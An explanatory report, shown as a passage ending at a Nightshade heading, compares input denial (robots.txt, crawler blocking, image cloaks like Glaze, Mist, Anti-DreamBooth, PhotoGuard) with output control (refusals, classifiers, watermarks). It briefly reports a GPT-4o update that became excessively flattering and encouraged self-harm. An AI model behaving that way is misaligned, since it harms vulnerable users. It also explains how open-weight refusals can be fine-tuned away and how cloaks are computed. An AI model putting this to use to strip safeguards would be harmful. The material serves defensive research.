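# Denying Inputs or Controlling Outputs: How Well Each Limits Harm from Generative AI

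## What does it mean to deny inputs or control outputs?

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, audio or video on request. They can do this because they were trained on huge collections of existing material, most of it from the internet. People have used them for good purposes and for harmful ones, such as copying a working illustrator's style, making fake nude pictures of classmates and writing code to break into computers.

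Attempts to limit harm from generative AI fall into two groups. *Input denial* means keeping data away from a model by preventing its collection, its use in training or any useful processing of it. A news site does this when it blocks scrapers, and a company does it when it leaves virology papers out of its training set. *Output control* means governing a finished model in use. The model may decline a request, a separate program may block the answer, or a picture may carry a hidden mark showing that a machine made it. How well these methods work depends a great deal on who runs the model and whether the defender or the attacker is the last to adapt.

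### From scraped pages to a finished model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose model into six stages: data collection and curation, pretraining, fine-tuning and other post-training, integration into a product, release, and updates after release. Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download, is a good example because its workings are public.

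Developers train image generators on captioned pictures scraped from web pages. One such dataset, LAION, holds 5 billion images from 3 billion pages, according to *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a protection tool for artists. Collectors of such datasets typically removed only the pairs whose captions were very short or didn't match the picture, so copyrighted paintings and private photographs stayed in.

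Training an image model directly on pixels takes a lot of computation, much of it used on detail that nobody would notice. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, avoided this by compressing the images first. An encoder turns an image x into a much smaller grid of numbers, z = E(x), called its latent representation. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions. A matching decoder turns the grid back into an image.

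The learning then happens on these grids. The training program adds random noise ε to z, with the amount depending on a randomly chosen step t, and a network called the denoiser tries to work out what noise went in. Its error on one example is

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖²

where z_t is the noisy grid, y is the caption in numerical form and ε_θ is the denoiser's guess. Training adjusts the denoiser's parameters θ, over and over, to bring the average error down. The caption matters because it tells the denoiser what the picture underneath the noise is supposed to show. In Stable Diffusion the denoiser has about 860 million parameters and the text encoder another 123 million, by the count in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook.

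To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes some of it at each step, guided by the user's prompt, and decodes the result. It uses the model's parameters and doesn't look anything up in the training set. The parameters mostly hold general patterns from the training pictures, though models do memorise a portion of their training data almost exactly. Image cloaks exploit a weakness in the encoder. A cloak, or protective perturbation, is a small change to a picture that people barely notice but that makes its latent representation misleading.

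Language models go through the same stages with text. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller dataset. Developers show the model good answers to imitate, or reward the answers that human raters prefer. Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests but does not remove the knowledge it would need to fulfil them.

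The order of these steps matters for safety. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers have great difficulty removing it afterward. This is the main argument for removing dangerous material before training starts.

Developers then build the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content filters to models such as GPT-5. The table shows where the main protective measures apply in this process, from the first data scrape to the spread of a finished picture or text.

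| Stage | Input denial | Output control |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Websites turn scrapers away; artists and people in photos cloak images before posting; developers filter the training set | |
| Pretraining | The model never sees what the developer filtered out | |
| Fine-tuning | Cloaks interfere with training on an artist's work | Developers train the model to refuse |
| A user's request | Cloaks interfere with the editing of an uploaded photo | Refusals take effect; classifiers screen prompts and answers; the system adds watermarks or labels |
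| Spread of the result | | Platforms and viewers check watermarks and provenance labels |

### Two very different parties deny inputs

Artists, website owners and people who appear in photographs own data that someone else wants. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates their position with a portrait photo posted online. A recognition service may link the face to a name, a scraper may add the photo to a training set, or a generator may put the person into scenes that never happened. The owner has to build any protection into the file before posting it, because anyone who copies it can later compress, restore or clean their copy. The owner usually can't inspect the model that will process the photo either, so they have to compute the protection on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one.

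A developer who filters training data is in a much better position, because they see the whole dataset, decide what to drop, train the model and can test whether the knowledge is missing. If it isn't, they can improve the filter and train again, though this is expensive. Privacy specialists would recognise this filtering as a form of data minimization, which means collecting and keeping only the data needed for a stated purpose.

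Cloaking and filtering also face different opponents. An artist's cloak has to remain effective against the person training the model. A developer who removes virology papers controls the training run and wants the model to lack them. In that case, the opponent is a later user, who had no say in the training data. So a cloak's failure is not, on its own, evidence that filtering will fail. But filtering requires a willing developer, and artists took up cloaks because the companies training on their work hadn't asked permission.

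### Why a prompt filter counts as output control

Many AI services run a safeguard classifier, a separate program that checks each prompt and stops the dangerous ones before they reach the model. Although engineers call it an input filter, it is a form of output control because it operates only after the model is built, the service's operator controls it, and its purpose is to prevent an answer. The filter doesn't remove any of the model's capabilities, so they are all available again if the filter is removed.

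Other researchers draw the line in the same place. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, separate removing data from suppressing outputs, and treat screening prompts as a form of suppression. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of training-data filtering by EleutherAI, a group that releases open models, likewise groups input filters with refusal training. Bogen and colleagues also warn against substituting one approach for the other, because suppressing an answer leaves the information in the model, and removing a document doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce something similar.

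Two cases don't fit this distinction neatly. Refusal training happens during fine-tuning, but it counts as output control because it shapes how the finished model responds without changing its knowledge. Cloaking a photo that a stranger then uploads to an editing service counts as input denial, even though the cloak takes effect when the model is used, because the person in the photo is trying to make the data useless to the model.

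### What changes when a developer releases the weights

A model's parameters are also called its weights, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer may still keep the training data and code private. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own hardware, fine-tune it and share the altered version.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterward. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times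 a month.

The benefits of openness include independent safety research and the option of keeping sensitive data on one's own machines. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models, unlike downloading them, takes substantial computing power and expertise, so for now the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But a single such attacker could remove a model's safeguards and share the modified version.

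### Four harms and the people behind them

Style mimicry means training a generator on a few of an artist's works so that it makes new images in that artist's style. The attacker can be anyone from a hobbyist to a large company. For a famous painter, typing the painter's name into a prompt may be enough, because the training set already contains plenty of labelled work. For other artists, the mimic fine-tunes an open model, which Shan and colleagues say can take as few as 20 artworks and under 20 minutes on a cheap consumer graphics card. A Reddit user copied the illustrator Hollie Mengert's style this way and gave the model away as a download. Mimics therefore often run the model themselves, although some companies have offered style mimicry as a service.

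Sexual deepfakes are fake explicit images of real people. The attacker often knows the victim, and Bengio and colleagues describe cases involving intimate partners and schoolmates. Attackers can make these images in two ways, which call for different defences. The first is to use a commercial "nudification" site. These sites run the model themselves, so the attacker needs only one photograph and a click, as *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual-deepfake communities on the forum 4chan, points out. The second is to do it themselves with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights frozen. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict particular people. Making one took as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes. The people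 depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and in a sample of 2,000 variants, 96% targeted women.

An attacker seeking biological or chemical weapons wants to know which steps to take, in what order, and what to do when a procedure fails. Much of this is published, but some of it is practical skill that people normally learn in a laboratory. Models can supply part of that skill too. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The attacker still needs equipment and regulated materials, which a chatbot can't provide. Experts disagree about whether the greater danger is a novice who gains basic competence or a trained person who works faster. A novice would probably use a hosted chatbot, where the developer can monitor use and intervene, while a well-funded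 group could run an open-weight model in private.

Cyberattackers include criminal gangs, groups linked to states, and unskilled buyers of ready-made tools. Attacks require general programming ability and knowledge of how software breaks, and defenders need nearly all of the same skills and knowledge. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion. Such reports come from companies monitoring accounts on their own services, so they mostly cover attackers who use hosted models. Developers have no record of what someone does with an open-weight model offline. Cyberattacks and weapons together make up what researchers call frontier risks, severe harms that the most capable models could enable.

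### How to compare the measures

A measure should first of all prevent harm from an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence exists and picks methods to defeat it. Zhang and colleagues grade image protections by what they have survived. The easiest test is a fixed model that handles the picture as expected, the next is routine processing such as compression and resizing, and the hardest is a deliberate attempt to remove the protection. They find that researchers have mostly tested these protections against static or weakly adaptive opponents. A protection that usually works against someone who isn't trying to remove it may still fail against a determined mimic, so the deliberate attempt is the test that should count.

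Every defence burdens legitimate users in some way, and they aren't always the people it protects. An artist who cloaks a painting slightly alters their own work, though 92% of the artists in Shan and colleagues' survey considered the change small enough not to disrupt the work's value. A classifier that blocks questions about software flaws hinders the security staff trying to fix them. Filtering biology out of a model's training set affects every student and researcher who later asks the model about biology.

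Some defences are easier to repair than others when they break. The operator of a hosted service can retrain a classifier and protect all users at once, including against a trick that worked before. Correcting a training-data filter means training the model again. A cloak is even harder to repair, because the artist can't recall copies that other people have already saved, and an attacker can keep those copies until a better removal tool exists.

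Releasing a model's weights reverses much of this ranking. Anyone can then run the model without its external classifier or fine-tune away its refusals. Filtering knowledge out of the training data holds up better, because an attacker has to find the material and train the model on it. However, EleutherAI's own tests showed that a filtered model can still use facts placed in its prompt. Cloaks don't depend on the developer's cooperation, so a release doesn't disable them. It does let artists compute cloaks using the model's actual encoder, though mimics can use the same encoder to practise removing them.

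## Can websites keep their content out of AI training data?

Website owners can keep some AI companies from collecting their pages, mostly those willing to cooperate. AI developers gather web data with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and download what they find. An owner can publish rules for crawlers, block them, or put pages behind a login or paywall.

### How robots.txt works

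The oldest of these tools is robots.txt, a plain text file in a site's top-level folder. Web developers introduced it in 1994 to stop crawlers from overloading servers, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, codified it in 2022. An illustrator's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /

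User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Each "User-agent" line names a crawler, and the lines below it apply to that crawler. Googlebot collects pages for Google Search. "Allow: /" opens the whole site to it, because every path on a site begins with a slash. GPTBot and ClaudeBot collect training data for OpenAI and Anthropic, and "Disallow: /" closes the whole site to both. The asterisk covers every crawler the file doesn't name, and the last line blocks those crawlers only from the drafts folder. The file therefore allows a new AI crawler that the illustrator has never heard of to take everything else.

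A cooperative crawler fetches a site's robots.txt file first, finds the rules that apply to it and skips the pages the owner has closed. The file doesn't block downloads, so a crawler that never checks it can still get those pages. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger protocol, describes robots.txt and its later imitators as declarations with no means of enforcement.

The example also leaves a gap because Google can train on pages that Googlebot collected for search, so the illustrator needs another rule for Google-Extended. This is a setting rather than a crawler. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, it keeps a site's pages out of future Gemini models without affecting the site's place in search.

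Keeping such a list current is hard because there are so many bots. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that the analytics company Known Agents tracks more than 2,000 AI-related ones. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to honour a shared opt-out drafted by an Anthropic engineer. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, explains that the site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt rule but replaces the crawler's name with `__usage_ai-training`. Microsoft will start following it on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to start early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic haven't given dates. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, warns that an existing rule with an asterisk won't count as this opt-out, so owners will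 have to edit their files.

The new signal saves site owners a lot of work, but it is still a request that crawlers can ignore. It has more backing than earlier attempts such as the "noai" tag, which the art platform DeviantArt proposed. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2024) found that tag on 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites.

### How many sites restrict AI crawlers

Website restrictions rose sharply after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) tracked this change across 14,000 web domains that supplied three open training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They compared monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024, and measured text in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens came from sites that fully barred at least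 one major AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5–7% overall and 20–33% among the largest and best-maintained sources. For news sites in that group, it rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year.

These figures describe the sites' rules in 2024, and the datasets didn't shrink. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, so it still contains pages from a newspaper that added a ban four years later.

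The surge then slowed. Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 consistently popular sites until October 2024. By then, 12–14% of the largest sites fully barred at least one AI crawler by name, compared with 8–10% of the others. Another 484 sites had dropped their rules against GPTBot, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. Zyte, which sells scraping tools, reports in *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) that 12.7% of leading sites ban AI crawlers by name. It also reports that 27.2% block all bots, which is hard to reconcile with other counts. Liu and colleagues found a blanket ban on fewer than 2% of their sites, and Deck reports about 2% among 1,000 leading English-language publishers in late 2026.

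Individual artists have much less control than publishers. Of 203 artists whom Liu and colleagues surveyed, 59% had never heard of robots.txt, though over 97% wanted some way to block crawlers. More than three-quarters of the 1,182 artists' websites the researchers also examined ran on one of eight hosting services. Of those services, only the paid version of Wix let users edit robots.txt, and none of the Wix users in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a simple switch to disallow AI crawlers, and 17% of its artists had turned it on. So few artists used these controls probably more because the settings were obscure than because the artists were indifferent.

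### Which crawlers follow the rules

To test whether AI crawlers comply with robots.txt, Liu and colleagues built two small websites that used the file to bar them, one with an asterisk, which covers all crawlers, and the other by listing each crawler's name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted between September 2024 and March 2025. Seven complied, including crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched robots.txt but downloaded the pages anyway. The ninth, ChatGPT-User, visited once without fetching the file.

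The researchers then tested assistants, which fetch a page when a user asks about it. The built-in tools of ChatGPT and Meta complied. Only one of 23 crawlers behind third-party ChatGPT apps properly fetched the file and obeyed it, and 20 never fetched it.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran a larger experiment at Duke University, testing four versions of robots.txt on one busy site for two weeks each. They started with a permissive baseline, then asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then told most bots to stay within one folder, and finally imposed a total ban. Eight search-related bots kept their access throughout. The table gives the share of each crawler's behaviour that complied with the rule. Under the total ban, 100% means the crawler requested only robots.txt.

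| Crawler (operator) | 30-second wait | One folder only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |

Average compliance across all categories of bot fell from 62% for the wait between requests to 26% for the total ban. Some of the compliance with the wait was coincidental, since many crawlers were already that slow. OpenAI's two crawlers respected the total ban but mostly ignored the narrower folder rule, so an owner who uses that rule to protect one gallery may not keep them out. During the ban, 15 of 47 bots never checked the robots.txt file. The two studies got different results for Applebot, which complied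 on Liu and colleagues' sites. The test files differed, and Kim and colleagues identified bots by the names they gave, so neither result establishes how Applebot behaves on other sites.

Assistants have since become less likely to follow robots.txt. In December 2025 OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would do so, on the grounds that a person, not a crawler, initiates each visit. Perplexity takes the same position and Google announced a similar policy in March 2026, while Anthropic says all its bots comply. PPC Land (2026) gives this history alongside figures from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites reached pages that the sites had closed to them. ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the sites that had barred it by name. TollBit has a commercial interest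 in such findings, but they are consistent with what OpenAI's documentation now allows.

### Blocking, logins and paid crawling

A server can also refuse to send the page. It checks each visitor's name, internet address or behaviour and returns an error, a puzzle or fake text to any it identifies as an unwanted bot. Many owners leave this to a content-delivery network, a group of servers that passes pages from a website to its visitors. Cloudflare's network covers more than 20% of web domains.

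To estimate how common blocking was, Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites, first as an ordinary browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. At least 14% of the sites blocked the crawlers. Only 35 of those 1,433 sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt, so studies that count only robots.txt rules miss much of the blocking.

Publishers have moved toward blocking every bot they haven't approved. At the start of 2026, the magazine publisher People Inc. went from blocking 2,000 bots to more than 30,000, Deck reports. Crawlers that collect pages for both search and training are a harder problem. If an owner blocks Googlebot to prevent training, the site also disappears from Google Search. Since July 2026, Cloudflare has offered all customers separate controls for search, training and agents acting for a user, according to *New options to manage AI traffic*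 (Cloudflare, 2026). But choosing "Block" for training still stops Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot, so an owner who wants to stay in search has to choose the weaker "Disallow" setting, according to *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026).

A login wall is stricter because the server sends pages only to account holders, and the owner can limit how many pages each account can load or close accounts that load too many. This can work for a subscription newspaper, but usually not for an illustrator who needs strangers to see a portfolio in order to attract clients.

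Paid crawling is meant to let publishers charge AI companies for access instead of simply refusing it. In July 2025, Cloudflare launched a private test of a pay-per-crawl scheme in which publishers set a price that a bot must pay before it scrapes, ITPro reported. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers* that Cloudflare shifted a year later to charging when content appears in an AI product's results. Both approaches depend on blocking crawlers that don't pay, since a company has little reason to pay for pages it can take for free.

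### How content gets out anyway

Fox points out that an opt-out affects only future training and doesn't remove what models have already learned. Common Crawl has stored hundreds of billions of pages since 2008, and developers can train on those copies without visiting the original sites. Image datasets such as LAION are a partial exception because they list links instead of storing pictures. An artist who takes a picture down keeps it from people who download the dataset later, but not from anyone who already has a copy.

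A rule on an artist's own site also doesn't cover copies on other sites. Artists post the same picture on several platforms, clients publish it, and fans repost it.

Other crawlers hide their identity. Kim and colleagues found signs that impostors were using the names of 18 known bots, although the numbers were small. For example, 33 of 9,103 requests under Googlebot's name came from networks that Google rarely uses. The university they studied already filtered out many fakes, so other sites may see more. Deck notes that Perplexity has used undeclared crawlers to get around robots.txt. Scraping companies also send requests through residential proxies, which make the traffic appear to come from people's homes. TollBit (2026) observes that a scraper can switch among dozens of such services, while most publishers rely on a single security tool.

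AI browsers are even harder to tell apart from human visitors. They show up in a site's logs as the ordinary Chrome browser and can solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out, according to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025). If the user has logged in, the agent can probably read whatever the user can. Fortune (2026) reports that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, though *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) notes that it was still a tiny share of AI traffic in 2025. Although fetching a page for one user isn't training, the text can end up in a training set if the company later trains on its chat logs, as Liu and colleagues point out.

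### What legal force an opt-out has

European law gives opt-outs some legal force. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone mine text and data from works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use, for example in machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations, and a draft of its code of practice told signatories to follow robots.txt, Liu and colleagues report. The United States has no equivalent opt-out, so site owners there have to rely on contract, copyright or other general laws. Longpre and colleagues describe robots.txt as not legally enforceable, though they say a site's terms of service may give its owner grounds to sue. Many American owners have gone to court. Reddit, for instance, sued Perplexity and three other companies over scraping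 in October 2025.

### What closing the web costs

Websites' restrictions also hurt organisations that don't build commercial models. Common Crawl only collects pages, but it was barred by sites holding 13.3% of the tokens in Longpre and colleagues' sample of C4's most important sources. More than 340 local news outlets were limiting the Internet Archive's access by May 2026, according to a report that Deck cites. Longpre and colleagues relied on that archive's old copies for their history of robots.txt, and later researchers will have fewer to work with. Academic groups also can't easily afford to license content at prices like those in News Corp's deal with OpenAI, which is worth more than $250 million.

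Restrictions also change the mix of content that remains available. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) summarises work by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, which found that reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. Liu and colleagues found popular misinformation sites among those that explicitly allowed GPTBot. Developers who respect the restrictions may therefore end up with worse training data than those who ignore them.

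Publishers that block AI crawlers can also lose readers. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked them through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, PPC Land reports. Allowing crawlers doesn't guarantee readers either. In a Pew study of 900 American adults, described in *terms.txt*, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. Pew didn't claim that the summaries caused the difference.

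### What restriction achieves for each harm

Restrictions can help a little against style mimicry. If the large developers comply, their next models will train on fewer of an artist's labelled works, and prompts that use the artist's name may imitate the style less well. But someone who fine-tunes an open model to mimic the artist needs only a few pictures, which they can save by hand from an ordinary browser.

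They do even less against sexual deepfakes, because an attacker who knows the victim may already have a suitable photograph on their phone, with no crawler involved.

Owners of websites with information useful for weapons or cyberattacks decide whether to restrict it mostly for commercial reasons. Stack Overflow, a forum whose programming answers help both attackers and defenders, removed its ban on OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, after the forum's owner signed a deal with OpenAI. Dangerous material is also spread over many sites, and one open copy is enough for it to end up in training data. A developer who wants a model to lack such knowledge has to filter the training data directly.

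Restricting crawlers helps most when a publisher has enough content to bargain over. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, now disallows all bots by default and admits about 60 by name, including three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with Dow Jones's parent company. A Dow Jones executive told Deck that the policy signals to others that they must negotiate. Individual illustrators don't have that leverage. Of the artists in Liu and colleagues' survey who had taken action against AI, 71% used Glaze to cloak their pictures.

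## How do image cloaking tools work?

Glaze, the tool those artists used, changes a picture's pixels slightly so that an image generator misreads its style. Similar tools cloak portraits, or photos that a stranger might edit. They all adapt a technique researchers first used to fool image classifiers. Most of the tools appeared in 2023, and their developers' claims of success date from 2023 and 2024.

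### The optimisation problem

A cloaking program starts with an image x and looks for a small change δ that shifts the image's latent representation as far as possible. In symbols, it tries to

maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖², with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the list of the image's pixel values, δ is an equally long list of changes, δᵢ is any one change, and E is the encoder. The double bars denote the distance between the two latent representations. The limit ε is the visibility budget. Image files usually store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each number rise or fall by at most 8.

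Most tools that attack the encoder aim for a particular wrong answer instead. They take the latent representation of some other picture, z_target, and

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖², with the same limit on δ

The usual method is projected gradient descent. The program works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would bring the image closer to the target, then moves each value one small step in that direction. If a value has changed by more than the allowed amount, the program pulls it back to the limit. It repeats these steps dozens or hundreds of times.

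Suppose an image has four grey pixels, with values 120, 130, 125 and 128. A toy encoder multiplies them by 2, −1, 3 and −4 and adds the results, which gives 240 − 130 + 375 − 512 = −27. If the target picture's output is 60, the program has to increase the image's output by raising the two pixels with positive weights and lowering the other two. The table shows this process with steps of 2 and a budget of 8.

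| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Encoder output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's weights | 2 | −1 | 3 | −4 | |
| Original image | 120 | 130 | 125 | 128 | −27 |
| After one step | 122 | 128 | 127 | 126 | −7 |
| After four steps | 128 | 122 | 133 | 120 | 53 |
| Every pixel brightened by 8 | 128 | 138 | 133 | 136 | −27 |

After four steps, every pixel is at its limit and the output is close to the target. Brightening the whole image by 8 also takes every pixel to its limit but achieves nothing, because the effects of the pixel changes cancel out. Random noise makes a poor cloak for much the same reason.

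A real encoder isn't a simple weighted sum, so the program has to recompute the useful directions after each step. It also has far more values to change. A 512 by 512 colour image contains 786,432 of them, and tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large shift.

Some tools replace the limit on each pixel with a limit on LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look to people. Raising either limit strengthens the protection but makes the cloak more visible. Shan and colleagues set Glaze's LPIPS limit at 0.05. Quadrupling it raised the tool's success rate only from 93.3% to 96.1% and made the changes plainly visible, although about a third of the artists they surveyed said they would accept even that.

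### Glaze: moving a picture toward another style

Cloaks against face recognition existed before Glaze, but Shan and colleagues found that they did little to stop style mimicry, even when the changes were highly visible. An image generator's encoder records objects, positions and colours as well as style, and the older cloaks used their limited changes to shift all of these. An illustrator who paints castles needs to keep a model from copying the style, but not from learning to paint castles.

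Glaze therefore tries to spend the budget on style alone:

1. It compares the artist's work with a large set of other styles and picks a target at random from those that are fairly distant, between the 50th and 75th percentiles.
2. It uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the artwork in the target style. The illustrator's castle becomes the same castle as Van Gogh might have painted it.
3. It computes a cloak that moves the original's latent representation toward the repainted version's. Both pictures show the same castle, so most of the difference between them is style.

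In the formula above, z_target becomes E(Ω(x, T)), where T is the target style and Ω is the repainting program. If a mimic fine-tunes a model on the cloaked pictures, the model learns to associate the artist's name with a blend of the two styles. Computing a cloak took an average of 1.2 minutes on a graphics card or 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

To test Glaze, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL·E-mega, an older open model, on work by four living artists and 195 historical ones. They showed artists four imitations next to four originals and asked how well the protection had worked. For Stable Diffusion, 93.3% of the ratings were "successful" or "very successful", compared with 4.6% when the training pictures were uncloaked. Garbled imitations also counted as successes, which is reasonable because they are of little use to a mimic. But the artists surveyed weren't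 neutral judges, since more than 88% of them wanted to use Glaze themselves.

There is also some doubt about which model the Glaze team tested. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* that they asked the team for its fine-tuning script and found that it used Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 2.1. They also defeated Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth with ordinary image processing, and the Glaze team responded with an update.

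### Mist: attacking the encoder and the denoiser together

Mist combines two attacks. One moves the picture's latent representation toward that of an unrelated image, by default a dense pattern of the word "MIST". The other, from Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, changes the picture to raise the denoising error that training normally lowers, so the model treats the picture as unlike a real image. Because this error depends on the random noise, the program draws new noise at every step.

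Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, found that the better attack depends on how the mimic copies the style. They tested two methods:

- *Textual inversion* leaves the generator unchanged and learns a new "word" that stands for the style. The denoiser attack worked best here, because the mimic used exactly the denoiser it was computed on.
- *DreamBooth* fine-tunes the denoiser itself, so an attack computed on the original denoiser loses some of its effect. Mimics rarely retrain the encoder, and here the encoder attack did better.

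The tests used mostly Van Gogh paintings and Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a budget of 17/255. Liang and Wu scored how many of the generated pictures resembled the source paintings. With DreamBooth, the score was 0.88 without a cloak, 0.38 with the denoiser attack, 0.26 with the encoder attack and 0.10 with Mist's default mixture. With textual inversion, the mixture did worse than the denoiser attack alone (0.22 against 0.02), so it is a compromise for artists who can't know which method a mimic will choose. Replacing the "MIST" target pattern with a photo of a building lowered the encoder attack's DreamBooth score to zero.

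This evidence is weaker than Glaze's because it rests on automatic scores of only 50 generated images per setting, and because Stable Diffusion could already imitate Van Gogh's style.

### Anti-DreamBooth: planning for a model that will change

The fine-tuning problem is most severe for portraits. With DreamBooth, an attacker can use a few photos of someone to train a model to associate that person with a made-up word such as "sks", and then ask for "a photo of sks person" in any setting. The cloak has to disrupt a model that doesn't exist yet, since the attacker will create it by training on the cloaked photos.

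Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, dealt with this by rehearsing the attack. Their program keeps a stand-in for the attacker's model and repeats three steps:

1. It copies the stand-in and fine-tunes the copy on a few clean photos of the person.
2. It adjusts the cloaks on the photos to be protected so that the copy's denoising error goes up.
3. It fine-tunes the stand-in on the newly cloaked photos, as the attacker would.

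After 50 rounds, or about five minutes on a data-centre graphics card, the cloaks had adapted to a model trained on cloaked photos. A simpler version used one fixed model fine-tuned on clean photos. It was slightly weaker on one of the two face datasets and about equal on the other. Versions that aimed for a specific target image barely worked, although Glaze relies on targets.

The researchers tested the method on 50 people from each dataset, mainly with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Cloaking raised the share of generated images with no detectable face from 7% to 63% on VGGFace2, but only from 10% to 31% on CelebA-HQ. Forty volunteers also judged sets of six images made from VGGFace2 photos. On average, they rated 4.72 of the six as good quality without cloaking and 0.42 with it. The number they judged to show the right person fell from 3.70 to 1.16. The cloaks usually ruined the image, but some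 images still resembled the victim, and one recognisable fake may be enough for a harasser.

### PhotoGuard: disrupting a single edit

Many attackers upload one photo and type what they want changed, without training a model. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) presents PhotoGuard, which was designed for this case and has two modes.

The encoder mode makes the photo's latent representation resemble that of a plain grey image. In the researchers' example, an attacker asks an AI editor to turn a photo of two men watching tennis into "two men in a wedding". The editor no longer has useful information about the original scene but still follows the prompt, so it produces a visibly flawed image of two men in wedding suits.

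The diffusion mode targets the whole editing process, f, and searches for the change δ to the image x that minimises ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖², where x_target is a grey image. The finished edit then also fails to follow the prompt, and the suits disappear. This takes much more computation because the program must trace the effect of each pixel through every denoising step. The full calculation didn't fit on a graphics card with 40 GB of memory, so the researchers traced only a few steps.

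The researchers tested the encoder and diffusion modes on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a budget of 16/255. For 60 edits, they compared the results from cloaked and uncloaked photos using FID, a standard measure of the distance between sets of images. Random noise of the same strength scored 83, the encoder mode 131 and the diffusion mode 168. These scores show that the cloak changed the edits, but not that it made them harmless, for which the researchers relied on example pictures. They used the same random seed for each pair of edits, which isolates the cloak's effect, but a real attacker can try many seeds and keep the best result.

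### Nightshade: teaching a model the wrong meaning of a word

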